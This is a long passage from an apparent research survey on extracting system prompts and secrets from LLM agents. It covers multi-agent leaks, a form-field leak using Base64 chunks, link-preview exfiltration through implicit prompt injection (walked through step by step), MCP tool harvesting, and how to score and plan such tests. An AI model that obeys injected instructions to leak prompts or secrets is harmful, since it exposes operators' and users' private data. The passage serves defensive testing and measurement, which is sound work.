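Wang and colleagues also tested 20 applications that they call real-world, though they deployed all of them themselves. Ten were published examples for CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems, and ran on the researchers' own machines. Doctoral students designed the other ten for Coze, a platform that hosts such systems. MASLEAK recovered 63% of system prompts word for word from the CrewAI applications and 62% from the Coze applications. It recovered no complete prompts from one CrewAI application, which wrote screenplays.

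These results make it likely that similar commercial systems were vulnerable in 2025, but the researchers did not attack anyone else's systems. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. MASLEAK depends on each agent copying an odd message into its output, which newer models may do less often.

Standard defences helped only moderately. Wang and colleagues tried adding a warning to the agents' instructions, repeating the task after the user's text, and placing that text between special markers. Each measure reduced word-for-word recovery with GPT-4o-mini from 62% to between 46% and 48%. According to the researchers, the effect was weak because these defences focus on the user's original input, while the later agents receive the attack from another agent.

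### What the attacker can see and where the attempt fails

JustAsk's agent can read each reply from the target model and adapt, changing its approach after a refusal or asking about the next rule once the model reveals one. The attempt fails if the model won't disclose its instructions, and it can fail unnoticed if the model invents instructions and the agent accepts them.

An attacker using MASLEAK sees only the final output. If it contains an ordinary answer, the request may never have reached the target, the target may have refused, or the last agent may have left out the leaked text. The attacker can't easily tell which happened, so they learn little from a failed attempt.

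Attackers can still send more messages. If each attempt had the 0.504 chance of success in the bicycle shop example, and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 88% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent, because an agent that drops irrelevant text from one message will probably do the same with the next.

Claude Code's subagents were also hidden behind another agent, but that agent worked for the attacker. It forwarded the request, read the refusals, tried again and reported what it learned. The request was almost certain to reach the subagents, and any leaked text was almost certain to get back to the attacker, so the subagents' refusal was the main obstacle. Placing an agent behind a coordinator offers little protection if the coordinator will question it for the user.

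*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a different kind of system, in which a coordinator may rewrite each query before sending it to one subagent. The attacker trains models to write messages that reach a chosen subagent and make it leak. That subagent writes the final response, so no later agent can remove the leaked text. With the rates from the bicycle shop example, the chance of success would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

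Attackers also start with different levels of access. In *WebWeaver* (2026), the attacker controls one agent in the system and works out the connections from the messages that agent receives. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) uses only the public interface to ask agents about their roles and instructions or to ask the system for a list of its specialists. A language model then combines the answers and fills any obvious gaps with plausible roles and connections, so the resulting map can contain guesses even if every answer was accurate.

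*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* reports that extraction is less successful when the attacker can see only part of the final output. If the bicycle shop's last agent could return only a date and a refund amount, the discount rule could not appear in the reply, even if the second agent had disclosed it to the third. The rule could still leak if any of the agents had another way to send text to the attacker.

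## Leaks that do not appear in the chat reply

An agent that can fill in forms or load web pages can send out text without writing it in the chat. ToolLeak did this through the input of a tool that the attacker controlled. Two reports from early 2026 describe leaks that need no hostile tool. In the first, the hidden instructions came out in one of the application's own forms. In the second, an agent read instructions on a page that its harness had fetched, then put a secret into a web request. Someone who checked only the chat would usually have seen a normal answer.

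### An assistant that could give only fixed replies

*Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, a January 2026 blog post by the security consultancy Praetorian, describes an assistant inside a company's administration software. Users typed requests in plain language, for example to add a colleague's account, find a device or change a setting. The model matched each request to one of a few permitted actions, called intents, and picked out the details the action needed. The application then entered those details in a form and displayed a fixed message telling the user to check them. If a request matched no intent, the user got a standard help message.

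Developers have good reasons to restrict a model like this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar design, the action selector. The model chooses from a list of predefined actions and never reads what they return, so outside text in the results can't redirect it. Fixed replies seem to protect a system prompt even more directly, since the model can't print it in the chat.

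However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also allow actions with blanks for the model to fill in, such as a database query with a missing value. The list limits which actions the model can take, but not what it writes in the blanks. Praetorian's assistant had such blanks for a new user's name and email address.

### How the form became the sink

Praetorian's testers needed a message that resembled a supported request closely enough for the application to act on it and also directed the model to use part of its hidden instructions as one of the details. They asked the assistant to add a user. It selected the right action and wrote the opening of what appeared to be its system prompt into the email field, while the chat displayed the usual message.

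The testers had the model encode the text in Base64, which turns any text into an unbroken string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A passage with line breaks could then fit in a one-line field, and a filter for readable text might miss it. The field cut off long entries, so each request yielded about 100 characters of the prompt. The testers repeated the request for later passages and joined the pieces. The device search box also worked as a sink.

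*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* has a formula that helps explain why the restriction failed:

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the user's message, θ is the system prompt, y is what the user can observe, and f is whatever the application does to the model's output before the user sees it. In a plain chatbot, f changes nothing. In Praetorian's assistant, f replaced the chat text with a fixed message but left the field values unchanged.

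This is a single report on one kind of system, from Praetorian, a consultancy that sells security testing. Praetorian doesn't name the client or the model, or say how many attempts failed. It reports recovering the full prompt but doesn't describe comparing it with the original. The only passage it prints introduces an administrative assistant for an enterprise management system, a role a model could have guessed from the application around it. Models also miscount characters, so the joined pieces could overlap or leave gaps.

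The route itself is easier to believe because researchers have found a similar one in agents that operate a screen. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* tested six such agents, all running GPT-4o, on phones, websites and desktop computers. The attacker's web page displayed a request as ordinary visible text. The agent read the request from the screen and could leak its system prompt by typing it out. The text recovered by the paper's attack was on average 12.2% closer to the real prompts than the text recovered by older attacks.

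When a model's replies are restricted, the risk of a leak depends on what its actions let it write. Praetorian therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting what a model can say is "meaningless" if it can still act. Suppose the bicycle shop allows its agent only fixed replies but lets it fill in a "special requests" field on a booking. A customer could get the agent to write the 20% discount rule there, then read it on the booking page. If the agent could only open the cancellation page or the payment page, it would have no field to write the rule in.

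### Instructions that arrive with a link

The attacker in Praetorian's case typed the request, but *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a web page and never messages the agent. "Egress" is the security term for traffic leaving a network.

Many assistants fetch a page as soon as a link to it appears in the conversation, to collect its title, description and some of its text. Any instructions on the page enter the context at the same time. Lan and colleagues call this implicit prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection in which the harness adds the text automatically, without the user requesting or seeing it.

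If the bicycle shop's agent could make web requests, the attack would go like this:

1. A customer pastes a link to a cycling route and asks how long the ride is.
2. The harness fetches the page and adds its title, description and text to the context.
3. The description, which browsers don't display on the page, contains an instruction. It presents a web request as a routine check and calls for a private value from the context to be part of the address.
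4. The model outputs a call to the web request tool, with the private value in the address.
5. The harness sends the request, and the attacker's server records the address.
6. The model tells the customer that the ride takes three hours.

The attacker doesn't need an answer from the agent, because the server log already contains the private value.

### What Silent Egress measured

Lan and colleagues at eBay built a small assistant in Python and ran it on qwen2.5:7b, an open-weight model that fits on an ordinary computer. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The malicious instruction was in the page's title, description, main text or link text. The link led straight to the malicious page in half the runs and passed through redirects in the other half. The instruction was to send either the whole secret in one request or a fragment in each of four requests. The researchers ran each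 of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. The location of the instruction made little difference when the attacker wanted a single request, and the redirects made almost none.

The 88.1% counts every run in which a request arrived, whether or not it carried the secret. Lan and colleagues also report how often the first request contained sensitive data, and their figures for the 16 combinations add up as follows:

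| Instruction | Runs | A request reached the attacker | First request contained sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole secret at once | 240 | 238 (99%) | 232 (97%) |
| Send it in four fragments | 240 | 185 (77%) | 63 (26%) |
| Both | 480 | 423 (88%) | 295 (61%) |

The result for single requests is clear, but the figures for fragments are hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of those runs, but among the first three requests in only 15.8%. The second share can't be lower than the first, so at least one of the two figures is wrong or doesn't follow the paper's definition.

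In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless, so a check on replies would have missed about 400 of the 423 cases. Lan and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a reply was harmless, but an agent that treats the web request as a separate step would probably leave the secret out of its page summary.

The secret was an invented API key that the researchers had placed in the context. The system prompt described only the format for calling tools, so it held nothing worth stealing. Lan and colleagues list system instructions among the things an agent should keep confidential, but their experiment did not test whether these would leak.

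A system prompt could leak the same way, but probably less easily, because several thousand characters are harder to copy into a web address than a short key. A long prompt might need many requests, and asking for four instead of one reduced the share of runs that reached the attacker from 99% to 77%.

### How far the result applies to other agents

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made the test easy for the attacker. The key was plainly visible to the model, and the system prompt contained no instruction to protect it. The user also asked about the page in every run, so the experiment didn't cover links that an assistant previews without being asked.

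They suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more closely and use tools more reliably. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a similar leak on six models, telling each agent to keep a token secret. When the page contained open instructions to send the token out, qwen2.5:7b leaked it in 10% of trials and GPT-4o in none. When the page presented the token as a routine part of the job, such as a checksum or a configuration value, the rates rose to 62.5% for qwen2.5:7b and 40% for GPT-4o.

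GPT-4o leaked less than the smaller model under both kinds of wording, but two of the eight reworded pages worked on it every time. The success rate depends on the combination of model, agent and wording, so the 88.1% from Silent Egress is a poor estimate for any other combination. Both models are also far behind the ones companies deploy in late 2026.

Rahman and Kim also tried some of these pages on the ChatGPT product, and the token never appeared in its replies in 48 valid trials. They connected no other services and scored only the reply, so the result can't rule out that ChatGPT sent the token in a background request.

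OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent can leak data by loading an image or previewing a link, even if it writes nothing sensitive in the chat. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if a separate crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing a user's private data is unlikely to pass this check. If an address fails, ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user first. OpenAI says this protects against leaks through the address itself but doesn't make the page's content trustworthy.

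### What a tester has to record

To find leaks of this kind, a tester has to record what the agent does as well as what it writes to the user:

| Record | What it should include | Example of a leak it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Every argument in full, including those of calls that failed or that the harness blocked | The secret in the address that the model gave to the web request tool |
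| Fields | The value as the model wrote it, even if nobody saved the form | Encoded instructions in Praetorian's email field |
| Network traffic | Full addresses, redirects and any data sent with the request | The request that arrived at Lan and colleagues' collection server |

A form field can leak text before the form is submitted. In Praetorian's case, the attacker could read the text on the form before anyone pressed the button to create the account. A tester who searched only the database of saved users would have found nothing at that point.

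Tool calls are the easiest of the three to record safely. Rahman and Kim gave their agents imitation tools that saved the arguments and never opened a connection, so no data could escape during the test. This method reveals what the model tried to send, but not whether a real harness would have blocked the request or where a redirect would have taken it. Lan and colleagues let the requests reach their own server, which recorded what arrived.

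Sometimes the messaging app, rather than the agent, makes the request that leaks the data. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, describes how this happens with agents that people talk to through apps such as Telegram or Slack. An attacker's instructions lead the agent to put a link in its reply, with private data in the address. The app then fetches a preview of the link, which sends the data to the attacker before the user clicks anything. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed to this in its default Telegram set-up. The agent made no web request, so its tool calls would look normal. The reply does contain the data, but only someone who inspects the link's full address would notice it. The request appears in the receiving server's log.

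Complete records are of little use if the tester searches them only for the exact secret. Praetorian's recovered text was in Base64, and Lan and colleagues' fragments were four characters long, short enough to pass for ordinary technical data. Rahman and Kim's filter searched outgoing calls for the token but missed every copy that GPT-4o had written backwards. A tester therefore has to decode the recorded values and join the requests from one session before searching them.

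In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) give a larger estimate of what reply checks miss. They ran teams of agents on tasks involving private data, such as medical and financial records, and looked for exposed data that the task didn't require. Of 4,979 runs, 27.2% exposed such data in the final reply, and 68.9% exposed it in the reply, in messages between agents or in shared memory. In the other 41.7% of runs that make up the difference, the reply was clean but the messages or memory were not. The abstract gives 41.7% as the share of violations missed, but it is a share of all runs. Among runs with a violation, the share missed is about 61%.

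Those figures concern personal data and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also count data passed between agents inside the same system, which an attacker may never see. By contrast, *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the private items the agent used internally in each attempt with those an attacker could recover from what they could observe.

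Testers looking for leaked system prompts need to make the same distinction. The harness gives the model the whole prompt on every call, so finding it in an internal log shows only that the agent was running normally. Testers also have to establish who can read the text in each place it appears. The bicycle shop's discount rule is harmless in a log that only the shop's developers can open, but it has leaked if it appears in a booking field on the customer's screen.

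## How testers decide whether the recovered text is the real prompt

Two weeks before HiddenLayer published its addition tool, a researcher at the security company Tenable had tried to collect system prompts in a similar way. Tenable's blog post *MCP Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an MCP tool that took the system prompt as an input and returned a score, to make the exchange look like an analysis. The researcher connected the tool to several models through 5ire, a client that makes switching between them easy.

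Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled in what looked like part of its instructions for running tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do the same. GPT-4o wrote something different each time, so the researcher suspected it was making the text up. The researcher had nothing to compare the outputs with, so couldn't say for certain whether any of the text was real.

Developers usually don't share the actual system prompt, which testers call the ground truth, and a model can generate a convincing fake. A tool call may make a fake more likely, because the model has to fill in the field even if it doesn't have the right text. GPT-4o's changing answers don't prove that its text was made up, since a model can also paraphrase a real prompt differently each time.

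### Comparing the text with a published prompt

The simplest check is to compare the recovered text with a published copy of the prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, which they tested in March 2024 for a later version of *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. Their recovered text was very close to a public version of the prompt from nine days earlier, but it lacked three sentences, all about contested views or stereotypes, and had an extra one about links and videos.

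When HiddenLayer compared the prompt it recovered from Claude with older published ones, the recovered text lacked passages on sensitive subjects and had an extra sentence. HiddenLayer got the same text through several languages, and so considers it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt since the older ones were published. A model that always skipped the sensitive passages would have left the same gaps, but that wouldn't explain the extra sentence.

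A close match with a published prompt is strong evidence, provided the model couldn't have learned the published text in training. A poor match proves much less. *AISPA* (2026), a study of system prompts from public collections, compared copies of the same product's prompt with this formula:

overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of one copy + length of the other)

The two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26.1%. The study attributes this to different extraction dates and tool sets, and does not treat the low overlap as a sign that either copy is fake.

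Length alone can also lower the score. Suppose one collection has a prompt of 10,000 characters, and another has the same text followed by 30,000 characters of tool definitions. The overlap is 2 × 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 40%, even though the second copy contains all of the first.

### Repeating the attempt

When there is no published copy, testers can repeat the extraction and see whether the same text comes back. Maintainers of the public prompt collections told the *AISPA* researchers that they do this in separate chats and also check whether the prompt suits the product.

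Zhang and colleagues sent each target model up to 105 requests, most of them written by GPT-4. A small model, trained on 16,000 earlier extractions, then compared each reply with the others to estimate how much of the real prompt it contained. When the estimate was at least 90%, the guess was right more than nine times in ten for most of the target models, and eight times in ten for the weakest, Alpaca-7B.

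These figures are less impressive than they look. Depending on the model, between 68% and 95% of the best guesses were correct, so the method had few wrong ones to catch. The prompts were also fairly short. Every target had one, so the experiment didn't test how the method would do with a model that had no system prompt and made one up.

A model can also invent the same thing repeatedly, because every attempt draws on the same training. Zheng and colleagues tried other techniques on the 11 models that had named the wrong company as their developer, and six never gave the right answer, even though their replies agreed with each other.

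How much agreement is worth depends on how likely it would be if the text were invented. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a recovered rule is real or made up. The rule is to be polite and helpful. Two attempts would both produce it 90% of the time if it were real, and 80% of the time if the model were guessing. After seeing both attempts agree, the tester should put the chance that it is real at:

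0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The agreement gives the tester almost no information. Now suppose the rule is the bicycle shop's discount of up to 20%. Two attempts would both produce it 60% of the time if it were real, but only 1% of the time if the model were guessing. The chance that the rule is real is now 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.01), or 98%. The percentages are made up, but the comparison shows why an odd, specific detail is better evidence than a page of general principles.

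Testers can estimate the second number in each pair by running the same requests on the same model with an empty system prompt. If the model produces much the same text, the agreement came from its training. This works only when the tester can access the model outside the product.

### Trying a different route

If testers repeat one request, they may also repeat its bias. For example, a request that mentions safety rules will tend to get safety rules back. Testers can reduce this bias by comparing text obtained in different ways.

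To check whether recovered text was real, Zhang and colleagues had production chatbots write out their instructions in languages such as Japanese or Finnish, then translated the results back into English. They were more confident that the content was real when it matched across several languages. Bing Chat disclosed its prompt in Japanese but not in English, probably because a filter blocked word-for-word copies.

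Different ways of extracting a prompt from the same model can share errors that come from its training, as the six persistently mistaken models show. A model inventing a typical system prompt would probably include priorities and constraints, so their presence is weak evidence that a recovered prompt is real. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless count it as further support that their recovered prompts usually contain both, as research on the instruction hierarchy predicts. Their comparison with the text in Claude Code's software package is much better evidence, because that copy can be obtained without asking a model.

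A tester can also give the recovered prompt to the same model and see whether it behaves like the product, but similar responses can be misleading. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* reports this test on six agents that operate a screen. Older attacks had recovered very little of these agents' prompts, yet agents running on the recovered text still wrote responses similar in meaning to the originals, apparently because the underlying model understood the task anyway. Most of them did not choose the same actions, so matching actions are better evidence than similar responses.

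### Exact match, word overlap and similarity of meaning

Researchers who write the system prompt themselves can check the recovered text against it, but they still need to decide how close the match must be to count as a leak. They mostly use one of three kinds of measure.

Exact match compares the recovered text with the prompt's real wording. In the version Zhang and colleagues use, every sentence of the prompt has to appear somewhere in the recovered text, and additional text doesn't matter. One changed capital letter makes the match fail.

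Word overlap measures how many words or tokens the recovered text and the real prompt share. Zhang and colleagues look for the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and count an extraction as approximately correct if the series covers at least 90% of the prompt. Requiring an exact match can give a much lower success rate. For one version of the open model Vicuna, the same attack recovered 42.5% of prompts by exact match and 94.2% by approximate match.

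For ToolLeak, Xie and colleagues measured similarity of meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts. This method can match a rule to a reworded version of it, but two texts on the same subject tend to score fairly high even if one contains none of the other's rules.

A single overlap score can hide two different questions. Suppose the true prompt has 1,000 tokens and the recovered text has 800, of which 600 are correct:

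precision = correct tokens ÷ recovered tokens = 600 ÷ 800 = 75%

recall = correct tokens ÷ tokens in the true prompt = 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%

Precision matters most to someone deciding how far to trust the text, since a quarter of it is wrong. Recall matters most to the developer, who wants to know how much got out. Approximate match measures only recall, and this extraction would fail it, although the attacker now has more than half the prompt. (The pseudo-recall used for ToolLeak on real products is not recall in this sense, because nobody knew the length of the true prompt.)

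Neither number shows whether the important parts leaked. The 400 missing tokens might be formatting rules, or they might include the only rule the developer wanted to hide.

### When a paraphrase scores worse than a reversal

Word overlap works poorly when the model describes its rules in its own words. Suppose the bicycle shop's prompt contains this 14-word rule:

- **Original:** Offer complaining customers up to 20% off and never mention this rule to them.
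- **Paraphrase:** Anyone who is unhappy can have a fifth knocked off, but keep it secret.
- **Reversal:** Never offer complaining customers up to 20% off, and mention this rule to them.

The paraphrase discloses everything but shares only one of the original's 14 words, "off", so its recall is 1 ÷ 14, or 7%. The reversal gets both halves of the rule wrong, but it keeps 13 of the 14 words in their original order, so its recall is 93%, which passes the 90% threshold.

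*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* demonstrates the problem using an instruction to check a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. The researchers scored two imitations of it, one that told the agent to refuse each step and another that kept the original meaning but reworded it and put it inside tags. They scored each out of 100 on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which compare words and short sequences, and on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual tokens.

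| Measure | Meaning reversed | Meaning kept, wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The reversed instruction scores higher on all four measures. The researchers conclude that these token-level measures are misleading for long, structured prompts, because common words and repeated phrases can raise a recovered text's score even when it has none of the prompt's working logic.

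### What the researchers propose instead

They recommend comparing the meaning of whole sentences and add two measures of their own. In Structural Keyword Matching, a language model lists the important terms in the real prompt, such as the agent's role, its tools and their parameters. The score is the share of those terms that appear in the recovered text. "Adversarial utility" is how much the success rate of a later attack rises when the attacker has the recovered prompt.

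The evidence comes from 150 system prompts, from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens long, given to a GPT-4o chatbot, and from the six screen-operating agents. On the chatbot, the attack that scored best depended on the measure. An older attack that has the model complete the beginning of its prompt scored higher than the researchers' own attack, ExtraHerO, on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. ExtraHerO scored higher on sentence similarity (75 to 61) and keywords (31 to 20).

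One of the paper's examples suggests that sentence similarity is not reliable either. In a test on a warehouse stock-control bot, ExtraHerO recovered the bot's functions and its rule for reordering when fewer than ten units were left. The older attack obtained only the bot's standard reply form, with a note that the bot needed a product number. ExtraHerO scored 85 for sentence similarity and the older attack scored 83, although their keyword-matching scores were 100 and 43. On one of the phone agents, the same older attack scored 74 for sentence similarity without recovering any of the keywords.

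Keyword matching is therefore the more useful of the paper's two text measures, but it can give credit for a keyword even when the recovered instruction is wrong. For example, a recovered prompt that told the bot never to use its reordering function would get credit for containing the function's name. The researchers don't report keyword or sentence scores for the calendar example, where this weakness might have shown, and they don't compare any of the measures with human judgements.

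The results for adversarial utility are less convincing. A simple injection attack on the chatbot succeeded in 13% of cases without a recovered prompt and 77% with the one from ExtraHerO. But the researchers also reworded the attack when they added the recovered text, which may account for some of the increase. One of the older attacks recovered only 0.3% of the keywords on average, yet its text still raised the success rate to 41%. Repeating the test with the new wording and unrelated text in place of the recovered prompt would show how much the real content helped.

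The choice of measure also affects how well a defence appears to work. When the researchers added an order not to disclose the prompt, ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 50 to 15, which suggests that the order stopped most of the leak, but its sentence similarity fell only from 81 to 73.

### Nevan's planted code

Testers can avoid most of these scoring problems by putting a random code in the system prompt and searching the replies for it. Security researchers call the code a flag and the exercise "capture the flag". Serpa and colleagues used this method in Nevan, their audit of models on OpenRouter.

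Every model had to protect the same 16-character code. A local server between the model and the attacking agent blanked out any exact copy of the code in the model's replies before the agent saw them. This kept the agent from typing the code into a later message and having the model repeat it.

The code makes a false positive almost impossible, because a model that invents a system prompt is very unlikely to include the right code by chance. Each of the code's 16 characters can be any of 62 letters and digits, which gives 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible codes.

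The agent first tried a few techniques that the researchers had chosen and obtained the code from 234 models. A request to translate the instructions into French accounted for 116 of them. Techniques from published research added two more. The agent then worked unattended for about five and a half hours and added 59. Finally, a researcher steered it through about 2,700 conversations with the remaining models, which added one more.

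The techniques are hard to compare because the researchers stopped testing a model once it had leaked the code. They tried later techniques only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. They tried French first, so its high count doesn't show that it works better than other languages.

### What "eight in ten" refers to

The 296 captures cover 82% of the 363 models, which Serpa and colleagues round to "eight in ten" in their title. The share is 86% without the 17 discarded models, some of which were no longer available or produced only audio.

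Both figures describe one company's catalogue on 6 October 2026. An obscure role-play model counts as much as one with millions of users, and many entries are versions of the same model. A few entries are services rather than models, and they forward each message to a model selected by the service.

The 50 models that answered but never disclosed the code include many of the newest and most capable, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Slightly older models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did disclose it. "Eight in ten LLMs" therefore poorly describes the models most people use.

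Resisting this test doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Serpa and colleagues point out that a failed attack shows only that the techniques they tried did not work.

### What a planted secret misses

A planted code shows only whether the model revealed that one string. A model that translated all its other instructions but left out the code would count as resisting, even though an attacker would have most of the prompt. Nevan's secrecy instruction covered only the code, so the model had no instruction to withhold the rest.

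Searching for an exact string also misses altered or partial copies of the code. Serpa and colleagues saw a partial leak from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but they still count it among the 50 models that resisted. A looser search would catch more of these cases but also make more errors. *Tensor Trust* (2023), a study based on an online game in which players try to extract each other's passwords from a model, calls robust automatic detection of such leaks an open problem.

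The code also had no meaning. Serpa and colleagues chose not to present it as a password or a customer's record, which they note models might guard more carefully. Models might also treat a discount rule differently from either, since they need the rule to answer customers but have no use for a random code.

A tester could learn more by planting several codes. If the bicycle shop put a different code in each of ten sections of its prompt and seven came back, the tester would know that the model had copied from at least seven sections. The shop would still have to read the recovered text to see whether the model had disclosed the rules around the codes, and the count could miss a section that the model paraphrased without its code.

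Testers can check recovered text by planting a code in the system prompt, but only if they can edit that prompt. Tenable's researcher could have planted a code in a prompt of their own and seen whether it reached the tool's log. This would have shown whether the tool can extract real text from each model, but not whether the passages from Claude and Gemini were genuine, because the researcher couldn't edit Anthropic's or Google's instructions.

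## Why tests of tools and context cover less than tests of direct requests

A tester can plant a code in the system prompt to recognise a leak, but still has to provoke one. Testing direct requests involves varying the wording of a message and reading the reply. When the requests arrive through tools, the tester also has to choose a tool, where in it to put the text, and a task that leads the agent to read it. Each choice can change the result, so the number of runs needed multiplies.

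### Two test plans

Suppose a tester sends each of 20 direct requests five times, because a model can answer the same message differently. That makes 100 runs. The tester then tries 20 injected texts on an agent with ten tools. Each text can go in any tool's description or in the output it returns, and every run needs a user's task for the agent to work on.

| | Direct requests | Injected texts |
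|---|---|---|
| Texts | 20 | 20 |
| Tools | none | 10 |
| Positions in the tool | none | 2 |
| User tasks | none | 5 |
| Repeats | 5 | 5 |
| **Total runs** | **100** | **10,000** |

At one minute per run, the direct requests take less than two hours and the injected texts take about a week.

The larger plan still covers only one model in one harness, puts the text in one tool at a time and stops after a single user message. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) adds another variable, the point in a chain of tool calls at which the agent reads the attacker's text.

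A hundred direct requests are not a complete test either, but that test is easier to extend. Adding ten requests to the first plan would take 50 more runs, compared with 5,000 for adding ten injected texts to the second.

Developers who know their product can shorten the list. At the bicycle shop, an outsider can write text in only three places: the weather tool's description, the results it returns, and any notes that customers leave on a booking. Testing twenty texts in each place, with five tasks and five repeats, takes 1,500 runs. A company that sells a model to thousands of developers can't shorten its list this way, because it doesn't know which tools they will connect.

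### How many runs it takes to see a rare leak

Five repeats may also be too few. If a leak occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is:

chance of missing the leak = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a leak occurs in 5% of runs, a tester has a 77% chance of missing it in five runs and a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it in 20. The tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

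The larger plan has 2,000 combinations of text, tool, position and task, so giving each one 59 runs would take 118,000 runs. The tester could avoid this if every combination leaked equally often, because the 10,000 runs would then count as one large sample. But if one combination leaked every time and the others never did, only five of the 10,000 runs would contain a leak. A tester who picked 100 of those runs at random would miss all five about 95% of the time.

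Real success rates can be well below 5%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates are for causing harmful actions without the user noticing, not for extracting prompts, and they combine many different attacks rather than repeats of one. But if a single attack worked in 0.5% of runs, a tester would need 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, compared with 34 runs if it worked in 8.5%.

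### Texts that fail in a new position

Using the same set of texts in every position is risky, though it can save a tester work, as *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows. The benchmark covers tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions in one tool's description to make the agent misuse another tool. It uses 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and has 1,348 test cases, written with the help of language models. The average success rate across 20 combinations of model and settings was 36.5%.

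Wang, Gao and colleagues then took attack texts from *InjecAgent* (2024), an older benchmark by Zhan, Liang and colleagues that places its texts in tool returns. They moved these texts into tool descriptions and tried them on one small model, Qwen3-8B. With the model's reasoning mode on, the borrowed texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. With reasoning off, the rates were 0.0% and 14%.

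They suggest that position matters because a tool's output is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that the model has had since the start. The borrowed texts were also bare commands, whereas the purpose-made texts specified when the agent should act and gave it a plausible reason. This helps in a description because the model reads it before it has any occasion to act.

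Wang, Gao and colleagues report no result for the same texts in tool returns on Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't prove that moving the texts caused the failure. The texts may have failed because they were out of date. *IterInject* (2026) found that InjecAgent's own texts almost never succeeded on four newer models, even in the position Zhan and colleagues designed them for. Whatever the cause, a tester who relied on the borrowed texts would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-8B could resist tool poisoning.

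Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, isolated the effect of position by putting the same text in different places. They built 30 long tasks in coding, tool use and office work, with 36 kinds of place where an agent could come across an attacker's text. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times as often in a project's README or TODO file as in a code or data file. Programmers write instructions for each other in README and TODO files, so an agent has some reason to trust instructions there more.

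The pattern varied between agents, so a tester can't check an agent only in the places where another one was weak. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports such differences. In its simulated workplaces, instructions planted in tools generally worked better than those planted in material such as emails. But OpenClaw resisted the ones in tools much better than agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits did. Neither study measured how position affects system prompt extraction.

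Even a benchmark that covers the right position may count the wrong result. MCPTox records a success only if the agent misuses a legitimate tool. It counts a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack, because the victim might notice the call. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. ToolLeak collects the system prompt through this kind of call, so MCPTox would count a successful extraction as a failure.

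### What InjecAgent leaves out

InjecAgent combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In each, Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has already called the right tool for the user's task and received the attacker's text in return, so the test begins with the agent's next action.

This is a sensible way to test whether an agent obeys text it has read. But it doesn't measure how often the agent would read that text in normal use, and as with ContextLeak, the actual risk depends on both rates.

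Zhan and colleagues also limited each case to one exchange with the user and at most two steps for the attacker. The field that carried the attack contained nothing else, whereas a real attacker might hide an instruction in the middle of an ordinary review. To strengthen the attacks, they added the same fixed phrase to each one. This raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 24% to 47% but lowered it on Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, perhaps because the phrase made the attack easier to recognise. A tester who used only attacks with the phrase would have underestimated the risk to Claude 2.

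These models are long obsolete, but one finding from the study helps with planning a test. Zhan and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how strongly an attack's success was associated with the user's task and with the attacker's instruction. The association was stronger for the user's task (0.31 for attacks that stole data and 0.28 for attacks that caused direct harm) than for the attacker's instruction (0.20 and 0.18).

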